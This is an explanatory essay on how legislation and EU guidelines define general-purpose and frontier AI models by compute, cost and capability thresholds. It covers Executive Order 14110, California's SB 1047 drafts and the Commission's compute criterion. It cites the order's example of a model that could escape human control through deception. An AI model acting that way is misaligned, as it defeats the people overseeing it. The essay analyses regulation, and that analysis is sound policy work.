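# Defining General-Purpose and Dangerous AI Systems by Capability Thresholds

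## Why laws single out some AI systems, and the terms this requires

Governments and AI companies now write many rules that apply to only some AI systems. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of "general-purpose" AI models, and laws in California and New York do the same for "frontier" models, meaning roughly the most advanced of their time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, twelve companies published or updated safety policies in 2025. These policies typically promise stronger safeguards once a system reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. Every such rule must define which systems it covers, often with a list of traits. People disagree about which traits belong on the list, how to measure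 them, and what should follow when a system has only some of them.

A rule covering all AI could avoid the problem, but Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argued against this because the term covers programs that play games, write text, predict protein shapes and diagnose eye disease, and their risks have little in common. Duties strict enough for the riskiest systems would be unnecessary for most others and might do harm. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose outside audits for companies at the frontier but acknowledge that small startups unable to afford even a light audit might not launch products.

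### What a bad boundary costs

When a rule covers only some AI systems, companies and officials have to be able to tell which ones. Without that clarity, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, cautious companies spend money on duties they do not have, while others do too little by mistake and face punishment. The public is also harmed by weaker protection, higher enforcement costs and lawsuits over what the rule covers.

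Such lawsuits can depend on the meaning of ordinary words. US law sets efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor of 1 horsepower or more was too powerful to be small. In 2011 a federal court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. The Supreme Court has since abolished the doctrine that required this deference, so an agency that defined "frontier model" today without explicit authority from Congress would be easier to challenge.

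A clear boundary can also become outdated. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could theoretically perform each second. Commercial computers improved so quickly that the government had to revise the threshold repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls did very little.

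Clear thresholds also encourage evasion, because a developer who knows the number at which duties begin can keep a system just below it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the gaming of thresholds and definitions as a weakness of schemes that classify AI.

Schuett uses two terms from legal scholarship to describe errors in a definition. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation, given the regulation's purpose, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. A single definition can be both. For example, a law that defined AI as any system able to achieve its goals would cover a harmless game-playing program but miss a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails at its goal.

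Many governments have not yet seriously confronted the difficulty of defining general-purpose AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied jurisdictions that regulate AI without hosting a frontier developer. Three-quarters of the binding instruments it mapped do not define general-purpose AI. Definitions appear mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where vague wording has few consequences.

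### Models, systems and what they can do

A definition first has to specify what kind of thing it covers. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that for today's neural networks, the AI model consists of the trained parameters (the numbers a network learns from data) and the architecture that arranges them. The AI system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Some systems also have scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools, keep a memory or act over many steps.

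The difference between a model and the system built around it can decide who is held responsible for a harm. When users of AlienChat, a Chinese application, received obscene material from it, a court convicted the application's developers and did not blame the maker of the underlying model, because components added around the model had drawn out the behaviour. The facial recognition company Clearview AI tried to use a similar distinction in its defence, arguing that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from the database of faces. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, though Sun and colleagues attribute that split mainly to differences in privacy law. The distinction also matters for regulation. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) points out that rules for models will not cover agentic systems such as OpenAI Codex,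 which can operate a computer and bring risks that the model alone does not.

A capability is something a model or system can do when someone prompts and equips it competently, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Equipment matters because a model with a calculator is better at arithmetic than the same model without one. Elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the best performance, also matters because a careless test may miss capabilities the model has.

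### Generality, advancement and danger

Rules for powerful AI target three properties that are easy to confuse when a single word such as "frontier" is used for all of them. Generality is the range of things a system can do. Advancement is how it ranks against other systems of its time, and danger is its ability to cause severe harm.

Bengio and colleagues contrast general-purpose AI with narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess. The boundary can be unclear. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of biological molecules and does none of a chatbot's tasks, but they class it as general-purpose because people can adapt models like it to many different problems in biology.

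A system can be general without being advanced. Schwab and colleagues cite the models of Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, which are general-purpose but fall below California law's threshold for frontier models on estimated training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). A system can also be general without being dangerous, such as an older model that can translate a letter and summarise a report but would be little use to an expert in any field.

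Sources differ on where the frontier lies. Sexton's list of seven frontier models in May 2026 includes Mistral Large 3, although Schwab and colleagues place its developer below the frontier. Brundage and colleagues use a third criterion, under which a general-purpose model or system is frontier if its performance across a broad set of benchmarks (standardised tests) is at most a year behind the best. A model can therefore stop being frontier without changing, because others have improved.

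The best chess programs are advanced, since they play better than any human, but they are neither general nor dangerous. Most definitions of frontier AI exclude them by requiring generality, though *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes models at the frontier of "specialized domains".

The usual example of a system that is dangerous without being general-purpose or state-of-the-art comes from chemistry. In an experiment reported in 2022, Urbina and colleagues reversed the scoring of a drug-design model so that it rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours the model generated 40,000 candidate molecules. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes some of them as deadlier than known chemical weapons, but the experiment did not establish this. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, nobody synthesised or tested any of the new structures,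 and the result shows only how easily someone can redirect a tool of this kind. The example still matters for definitions because the model would have failed any test of general ability, and redirecting it required no advance in the state of the art.

Still, two papers give reasons to treat the three properties together. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) argues that more capable models do well at a wider range of tasks, which creates more ways to cause harm, and that researchers understand novel models less well. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) combines the properties by defining frontier models as highly capable foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt to many uses) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Many of the proposed precautions have to begin before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, so the definition uses "could"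 and treats advancement as a warning sign.

This seems sensible as a warning sign for general-purpose models, but it does nothing about narrow ones. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues that existing laws should already deal with anyone who intentionally creates a dangerous narrow model. That argument fits the drug-design case poorly, because the people who built the tool meant it for medicine. There are many similar tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those it classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, so anyone could obtain and alter them.

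Another objection is to the emphasis on the frontier itself. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) records the view that "frontier AI" is a hype term that draws attention away from existing harms and towards hypothetical disasters. Sexton, who supports frontier rules, lists discrimination, deepfakes and scams among the harms that non-frontier AI can cause. This is a good argument against having only frontier rules, but it does not help a legislator decide where any frontier rule should stop.

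### "And" lists and "or" lists

A rule might cover only models that can find flaws in software *and* work for days without human help. This definition is conjunctive because each trait is necessary, meaning that a model without it is not covered, and only the two together are sufficient for a model to be covered. Changing "and" to "or" would make the definition disjunctive, so either trait would be sufficient without being necessary.

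Adding a trait to an "and" list can remove systems from coverage but never add them, so long "and" lists tend to miss systems that should be covered. Long "or" lists tend to cover systems that should not be, because each added trait can only bring in more systems or leave coverage unchanged.

Schuett recommends combining elements to make a rule more precise, such as by covering only facial recognition systems that are used in law enforcement and based on supervised learning (training on examples labelled with the right answers). Requiring all three conditions spares many harmless systems, but it would also exempt a police force whose supplier trained the same product by another method. Brundage and colleagues address the opposite problem, where a rule misses dangerous systems. Their definition of frontier AI is based only on general capability, so to catch dangerous specialised systems they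 would consider several thresholds, any one of which would be enough, with one for general capability and others for particular risks. How many false alarms to accept to avoid a miss is partly a question of values, and they expect different groups to answer it differently.

### From compute to capability to risk

Most of these rules exist because of risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A law could in principle set its threshold at a level of risk, as aviation regulators do when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But those regulators have long records of accidents and know how aircraft fail. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, notes that AI has no comparable history and may fail in ways nobody has seen.

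So rule-makers use proxies, which are easier to measure than what they care about. One proxy is capability. An evaluator can test whether a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen without estimating how many people will die as a result. But the test requires a trained model, and good tests are hard to build. Training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is even easier to measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and it is a single number that others can check.

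Compute therefore serves as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk, but either proxy can be wrong. More compute has generally produced more capable models, but better methods can produce the same capability with less compute. The same capability can also carry very different risks. Schuett gives the example of industrial robots and vending machines, which can both move physical objects. For AI misuse, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists the other factors that affect risk, which are how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared.

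*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that a proxy for a proxy is especially likely to drift from its purpose. It cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The Frontier Model Forum describes how a compute threshold can then exclude small models with harmful abilities and leave evaluators with too many large, harmless ones to test. It would use compute only as a first filter, and it regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise between compute and risk. This preference is unsurprising, since its members' own policies rely mostly on capability thresholds, but the reasoning is sound regardless.

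The links are easy to lose sight of. In their coding of legal definitions, Schwab and colleagues put a compute threshold under "capability-based", although a count of operations describes how a developer made a model and only indirectly what the model can do. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* keeps the two apart, and discusses five kinds of element that a definition can use alone or in combination:

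- Technical inputs: what went into the model, such as its training compute, its number of parameters or the type of data.
- Capabilities: what the model can do, in one field or across many.
- Risk: what harm the model could cause, and how likely or severe that harm is.
- Novelty: how poorly regulators understand the model, which drops out of the category as they become familiar with it.
- Deployment: where people use the model, who they are and how many.

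## How "and" and "or" decide which models a law covers

Two American texts from 2023 and 2024 combined several of these elements. Executive Order 14110 required some AI developers to report to the federal government and lasted just under fifteen months. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have imposed safety duties on the developers of very large models, but the governor vetoed it. Each text had two definitions of roughly the same class of model. The order used both at once, while the bill replaced one with the other as it moved through the legislature.

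### The five conditions in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". To fall under the term, a model had to:

- be trained on broad data;
- generally use self-supervision, which means learning from data that people have not labelled, for example by predicting the next word;
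- contain at least tens of billions of parameters;
- be applicable across a wide range of contexts; and
- perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The single "and" near the end of the list means that a model must meet every condition. The Commerce Department read it that way when it restated the definition in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), with the conditions lettered (A) to (E). A model with eight billion parameters therefore fell outside the definition however dangerous it was, as did a model of any size with only one narrow use.

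Some of the wording was loose. "Tens of billions" doesn't give developers an exact number to check against. "Generally uses self-supervision" could describe how companies usually build such models, which would exclude nothing, but Commerce made it a condition like the others in its lettered list.

The condition about dangerous tasks has "or" inside it. A serious risk to any one of the named interests was enough. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform well at such a task, which brought in models whose dangerous abilities were not yet on display. Written out, the definition was:

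broad data AND self-supervision AND tens of billions of parameters AND wide applicability AND (shows OR could easily be modified to show) high performance at tasks that seriously threaten (security OR the national economy OR public health or safety)

The order then listed three dangers. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or escape human control through deception. These are the most concrete part of the definition, but they were only examples, because the phrase "such as by" introduces them. A model that was very good at destabilising banks could have met the definition through its risk to the national economy without posing any of the three dangers. If the order had used "by" instead of "such as by", the list would have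 been exhaustive and the definition narrower.

Under the definition's last sentence, a model qualified even if its developer had added technical protections to stop users from reaching the unsafe capabilities. Without that sentence, a company could have argued that being unprotected was an unwritten sixth condition.

### The placeholder test covered different models

The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The reports had to cover training plans, the security of the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and harmful behaviour. A definition based on performance at dangerous tasks is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet. So the order also told the Secretary to set technical conditions for reporting,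 and supplied a placeholder until then:

more than 10^26 operations OR (mainly biological sequence data AND more than 10^23 operations)

Biological sequence data means records such as the order of the letters in DNA. The "or" gave these models a threshold a thousand times lower than the general one. None of the five conditions appears in the placeholder, and the two tests could easily disagree:

- Suppose a chatbot with 100 billion parameters, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, could guide a novice through making a weapon. It met the five-part definition but not the placeholder.
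- A protein model with two billion parameters, trained on sequence data with 10^24 operations, met the placeholder but had too few parameters for the definition.
- A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations on weather records alone met the placeholder, although its data were not broad and its uses were few.

The chatbot case was the serious one because *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* put the most capable models of the time at 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. If any general-purpose model then in use had been dangerous in the way the order described, its developer would probably not have had to report anything under the placeholder.

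The order's text suggests that compute alone decided which models had to be reported. One could argue that a model had to meet both tests, since the reporting duty was about dual-use foundation models, but that reading fits the text less well. It would join the two definitions by "and" and cover only their overlap, a smaller set than either. The order required compliance for "any model" above the compute figures, and *Legal Considerations* treats compute as the sole test for general-purpose models. Commerce's proposed rule worked the same way. The five conditions, which explained why the government wanted reports, appeared in its definitions, but the duty to notify began with any training run of more than 10^26 operations. The rule left biological models to a separate survey.

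Commerce estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and that the lowest compute threshold for reporting was above "all or virtually all models in use". The proposal was mostly about future activity and would have required companies to report training runs planned for the next six months.

### When "and" makes a rule wider

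The placeholder applied to large models and to large computing clusters, meaning groups of connected machines powerful enough to train them. Each had its own reporting duty, so the "and" widened the rule. The owner of a large cluster had to report even if nobody had trained a large model on it.

The next paragraph of the order used "and" in the more usual way. It concerned foreign customers who rent American cloud computing to train models that might help with cyberattacks. The rule covered a model if it needed more than 10^26 operations *and* its developer trained it on a cluster of machines in a single datacentre, with fast connections between them and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. The same model had to meet both conditions, so the second could only reduce the number of models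 covered. A customer who spread a very large training run over several smaller datacentres might have avoided the rule.

Commerce later proposed two changes to the definition of a reportable cluster. Raising the minimum connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second would have narrowed the definition, while dropping the requirement that the machines be in one datacentre would have widened it. The number of clusters covered could have gone up or down, depending on which clusters existed.

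President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), four months after the proposal and before Commerce had settled such questions. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, gives agencies some similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and creates a category of "covered frontier models".

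### How California's test changed between February and August 2024

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) in the California Legislature as SB 1047. It would have required developers of "covered models" to build a way to shut the model down completely and write a safety protocol before they began training.

The bill defined a covered model by its size and general ability and, unlike the federal definition, did not mention danger. Weapons, cyberattacks and crimes committed by AI appeared in a separate list of harms that developers had to guard against. In the February text, a model qualified if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, or if people could reasonably expect similar performance from it on common benchmarks. Another clause added models that fell short on a specific benchmark but had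 "otherwise similar general capability".

The February text referred to models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Read literally, this would have exempted a model of any size trained in 2025 unless it qualified under the performance test. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in its bill analysis for an April 2024 hearing that "in 2024" was left over from earlier drafting and that Wiener had agreed to remove it.

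They came back in May with a different job. The draft that the state Senate passed that month covered a model that met either of these criteria:

1. Its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations.
2. Its developer trained it with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well, on common benchmarks, as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

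The date fixed the standard in the second criterion at the 2024 level. Training methods improve, so 10^26 operations produce a better model each year, and without a date the standard would have risen too. Because it was fixed, the test would have reached smaller and smaller models as developers learned to do more with less compute. According to *Legal Considerations*, the clause was meant to "future-proof" the bill against compute thresholds that become obsolete.

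The criterion still depended on what one could expect from a given amount of compute. A developer could therefore apply it before training, when the bill's duties began, but two honest developers might expect different results from the same training plan.

The similar-capability clause was meant to cover models that needed less compute, and critics disliked it for that reason. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports concern that the bill would come to cover smaller models over time. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, from the bill's campaign website, offered reassurance that models above 10^26 operations, and others with similar capabilities, would cost over $100 million to train. That was about right in 2024 for models above 10^26 operations, but it could not stay true of the others, since training with less compute costs less.

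Wiener gave way on 5 June, when amendments to the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) replaced the performance test with a cost floor. A covered model now had to exceed 10^26 operations, *and* that compute had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, describes the floor as a way to exclude models from small companies. The final text, which both houses passed at the end of August, kept both conditions.

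### Four invented models under both drafts

The table applies the May draft and the final bill to four invented models. The "2024 yardstick" is the performance one could expect from a model trained with just over 10^26 operations in 2024. Costs for three of the models are based on the law firm Foley & Lardner's estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million at the time. The large but cheap model is trained in a later year, when compute costs a quarter as much. The table assumes that none of the four is a modified version of another model and that the final bill's compute threshold stays at 10^26 operations.

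| Model | Training compute (operations) | Cost of compute | Expected to match the 2024 yardstick? | May 2024 draft | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and costly | 3 × 10^26 | $300 million | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| Large but cheap | 3 × 10^26 | $75 million | Yes | Covered | Not covered |
| Small but equally capable | 3 × 10^25 | $30 million | Yes | Covered | Not covered |
| Small and weak | 10^24 | $1 million | No | Not covered | Not covered |

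The May draft covers three of the models, and the final bill covers one. Deleting the performance test excluded the small but equally capable model, and adding the cost floor excluded the large but cheap one.

In the summer of 2024 these differences were hypothetical. *Legal Considerations* points out that anyone training above 10^26 operations would have spent more than $100 million anyway, so the cost floor excluded nothing at first. The floor began to matter only as compute became cheaper.

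A little algebra shows how the drafts would have moved apart. Let *p* be the price of one operation, and let *M* be the amount of compute that is enough, with the methods of the day, to match the 2024 yardstick. A model needs to satisfy only one of the May criteria, so the lower limit decides. It needs to satisfy both of the final conditions, so the higher limit decides:

- May draft: the threshold is the smaller of 10^26 and *M*.
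- Final bill: the threshold is the larger of 10^26 and $100 million ÷ *p*.

At 2024 prices, $100 million ÷ *p* is also about 10^26, so both parts of the final test set about the same threshold. If the price of compute halves and better methods halve the compute a developer needs, the May threshold falls to 5 × 10^25 and the final one rises to 2 × 10^26 (leaving aside inflation, for which the bill adjusted the dollar figure). Ordinary technical progress would therefore have made the May draft stricter and the final one more lenient, although they started with nearly the same threshold.

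The final bill allowed a state agency to reset the compute figure starting in 2027, but only a new statute could have changed the dollar floor, apart from inflation adjustments. Lowering the compute figure to 10^25 would not have brought more models under the law, because a training run of that size cost about $10 million and would have failed the cost condition. With compute prices falling, the agency could have narrowed the definition but had no practical way to widen it.

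### The general rule, and where it needs care

If A is the set of models that meet one condition and B the set that meet another, then "A and B" is their overlap and "A or B" is everything in either. The rule that an added "and" can only shrink coverage and an added "or" can only enlarge it then becomes:

A ∩ B ⊆ A ⊆ A ∪ B

The symbol ⊆ allows the sets to be equal, so adding the cost floor could leave the set of covered models unchanged in 2024. The rule applies only to conditions on the same thing, not to the "and" that joined models to computing clusters. It also describes one addition at a time, while amendments often make several changes at once.

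The final version of SB 1047, for example, added an "or" as well as the cost floor. The "or" extended the bill to models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This could add only models derived from ones the bill already covered.

The bill's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, the repeated cost phrase acts as another "and", so a copy had to meet both the compute and cost conditions. A copy fine-tuned for $1 million would be neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless someone had also combined it with other software. Most fine-tuning costs far less than $10 million, so it is hard to believe that the drafters meant this. A court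 might have avoided this result by reading the phrase as a description of the compute limit.

In an exemption, "and" and "or" have the opposite effect. Under the June text, the developer of a covered model could avoid most of the duties through a "limited duty exemption" if it had good grounds to think the model lacked hazardous capabilities. Adding another way to qualify for an exemption (an "or") leaves fewer models subject to the full duties, while adding another condition (an "and") leaves more.

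Replacing "or" with "and" may also leave a requirement's meaning unchanged. Before June, a developer seeking this exemption had to rule out the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability *or* might come close to one. The amendment required reasonable assurance that the model did not have such a capability *and* would not come close. The two are logically the same, because ruling out "A or B" means establishing both "not A" and "not B". The standard of proof did change, because the amended bill specified that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. The final bill covered a narrower class of models but no longer offered their developers the exemption, which had been removed by August.

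### Why the governor rejected the final definition

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

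The first complaint is that the definition missed dangerous models, and the usual fix is to add an alternative test with "or". The May draft had one, but the legislature removed it after critics complained that it would cover smaller models. Even that draft would have met only part of Newsom's objection. It would have covered a small model with broad ability, but not a specialised model that was good at one dangerous task, because its benchmarks measured general performance. The separate threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110 addressed that problem better, at least for one field.

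The second complaint is that the bill covered harmless uses. Addressing it would require an extra condition, such as "and someone uses it in a high-risk setting". That condition would have fitted badly with the rest of SB 1047, whose duties began before training, when nobody yet knows where people will use the model. To satisfy both complaints, a legislature would need a longer definition that used "or" to add small dangerous models and "and" to exclude large harmless ones, as well as a way to tell dangerous models from harmless ones. California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 and again starts from training compute.

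## How the European Union tests for generality

The American texts mention generality only briefly and deal mostly with size, cost and danger. In the EU's AI Act, generality determines whether the rules for general-purpose AI models apply. Article 3(63), reproduced in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by what it can do. The model must show "significant generality" and be able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently, and other companies must be able to build it into a variety of products. Models used only for research, development or prototyping before release are exempt.

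A company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market has to document it, give information to the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The definition of such a model also mentions training on large amounts of data with self-supervision, but the words "including where" make this an example, whereas Executive Order 14110 made it a condition.

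Neither quoted phrase comes with a measure. Whether a range of tasks is wide depends on how finely one counts them, since "answering questions" could be one task or thousands. The definition also sets no standard for "competently", and a model that seems competent compared with an average adult may seem poor compared with a professional. Every company that releases a model still has to work out for itself whether the model meets the definition.

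Before the Act was final, *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) compared four ways to test whether a system is general-purpose: counting the distinct tasks it can do, measuring how well it does them, seeing how easily it adapts to new ones, and checking whether it can do tasks it wasn't trained for. The paper offered them as a starting point for lawmakers.

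### The Commission's compute test

The European Commission enforces this part of the Act, and it published its guidelines on 18 July 2025. It decided that a precise list of required capabilities was not feasible, because general-purpose models vary so much in what they can do and how people use them. It chose an "indicative criterion" based on training compute and type of output:

more than 10^23 FLOP AND (generates language OR images from text OR video from text)

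Language includes speech and computer code. The Commission puts language first because a model that generates it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video models usually have a narrower range, but the Commission counts them too because they can produce so many kinds of picture.

The compute figure comes from one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. Recital 98 suggests treating a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data with self-supervision. Compute combines the two quantities in one number. For many language models it is roughly

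C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with exactly one billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

Because training compute combines parameter count with the amount of training data, it can rank two models in the opposite order from parameter count alone. The Commission lists eight unnamed models with its estimates of their training compute. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens using 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which puts it below the threshold. The model with the fewest, 600 million, was trained on 36 trillion tokens using 1.3 × 10^23 operations, which puts it above. By the recital's parameter count, only the first is large enough. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality, but prefers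 a measure that small companies can estimate easily.

### Exceptions in both directions

The criterion is "not an absolute rule", as the Commission puts it in its answers to common questions. A model that meets it but can do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose. A model that falls short of it but does have significant generality, and can do a wide range of tasks competently, is. The guidelines apply this to ten invented models, which the table groups by type:

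| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad text model | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
| Text model with few abilities | 10^22 | No | No |
| Speech to text; text to speech | 10^24 | Yes | No, if narrow |
| Music with lyrics; sound effects | 10^24 | Yes | No, if narrow |
| Sharpening images; repairing images | 10^24 | Yes, according to the Commission | No, if narrow |
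| Chess or video games; weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No | No |

In six of the ten cases, the criterion misclassifies the model and the exception corrects the error by removing the model from coverage. No example shows a small model that is general enough to be covered, although that is the harder case for a developer who has found a way to train efficiently.

The two image tools also fit the criterion badly, because it mentions models that make images from text, while a sharpening tool starts from another image. This doesn't matter for these tools, which are too narrow to qualify anyway, but it leaves unclear whether a more versatile image editor would qualify.

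To use one of the exceptions, a company has to argue about what "significant generality" and a "wide range" of tasks mean, although the criterion was supposed to make interpreting those phrases unnecessary. The test works well for the many models that are clearly on one side of it, but for a disputed model it mostly provides a starting point for the argument.

The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22, a tenth of the final figure. The Commission raised it because several of the small models behind the draft figure came from universities and non-profit groups that had trained them purely for research, and it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act is meant to cover. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, records another change. Under the draft, meeting the test would have created a "rebuttable presumption" that a model was general-purpose,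 while the final version calls it only an indication. A presumption normally requires the company to prove otherwise, so the new wording is probably easier on developers.

Even the higher threshold covers many models. The research group Epoch AI counted at least 201 models at that level of compute and another 126 that might exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

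The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Testing for abilities directly

In a footnote, the Commission leaves open the possibility of using benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) designed such a test for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. Their paper is an outside study and has no official force.

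They began with theories of human intelligence, from which earlier researchers had derived 14 abilities relevant to AI. Testing all 14 would be a burden on developers, so Burden and colleagues kept four:

- Attention and search: finding the relevant items in a stream of information.
- Comprehension and expression: understanding meaning and putting ideas into words or another form.
- Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction: generalising from examples and learning from instructions.
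- Quantitative and logical reasoning: working with numbers and rules to reach new conclusions.

The ten they dropped are memory, sensorimotor interaction, visual processing, auditory processing, planning, communication, emotion and self-control, navigation, modelling other minds, and judging one's own confidence. They accept that other selections are defensible. Leaving out sensorimotor skill makes sense, since a model can do much intellectual work without a body. Omitting planning is more doubtful now that companies sell models as agents that carry out long tasks.

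Burden and colleagues recommend measuring the four abilities with ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which rates how much of each ability a question requires. A puzzle, for example, might require little attention but a lot of reasoning. An average benchmark score would measure the abilities poorly because benchmarks differ in difficulty and most questions require several abilities at once. A language model assigns the ratings using written rubrics, and human reviewers have checked the results. ADeLe's collection contains more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks.

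To measure a model's reasoning, an evaluator groups questions by how much reasoning they demand. At each level, the evaluator discards questions that demand more of some other ability than of reasoning, so that a failure of comprehension is not counted as a failure of reasoning. The model's reasoning score is the level at which it answers half of the remaining questions correctly.

The scores also help predict how a model will do on new questions. Given one question the model will get right and one it will get wrong, the predictor identifies which is which at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is decent evidence that the scores measure something beyond the particular test.

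### Comparing models with people

A score of 3.9 does not yet show whether a model is competent. Burden and colleagues propose calibrating the scale against people, so that level 3, for example, would mean a question that about one person in 1,000 can answer. Hundreds of questions for each ability might be enough for this calibration, and online volunteers could answer them.

The upper levels are difficult to test directly, because confirming that one person in 100,000 can answer a question would mean testing around 100,000 people. The proposal is to test people on moderately hard questions and extrapolate, or to recruit experts for the hardest ones. The choice of people also matters, because a model that beats the general public at scientific reasoning may do badly against graduates.

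The calibration is also hard to reconcile with the pass marks that Burden and colleagues try, which run from 3.0 to 4.5 on the existing scale. They offer 4.0 as an example of a justifiable mark. If level 4 meant a question that one person in 10,000 can answer, few people would be competent by that standard. The marks would have to be lowered once the human results were collected, or "competently" would take on a very strange meaning.

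### How much the choices matter

A regulator needs an aggregation rule to turn the ability scores into a decision. It can set a pass mark for the average score, or set one for each ability and count the passes. Burden and colleagues tested these options on 15 language models, using the ADeLe scale without the human calibration. Two of the four abilities have two parts each, so every model had six scores. The table gives two kinds of average for some of the models.

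| Model | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.26 |

The kind of average made almost no difference. A weak score lowers the harmonic mean much more than the arithmetic mean, but these models had few weak scores. Burden and colleagues conclude that the arithmetic mean is good enough, since it is the simplest.

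The number of models that pass depends heavily on the pass mark. Going by the published averages, eight of the 15 models pass at 3.0 or 3.5, four pass at 4.0, and only o1 passes at 4.5. The same models pass whether the arithmetic, geometric or harmonic mean is used.

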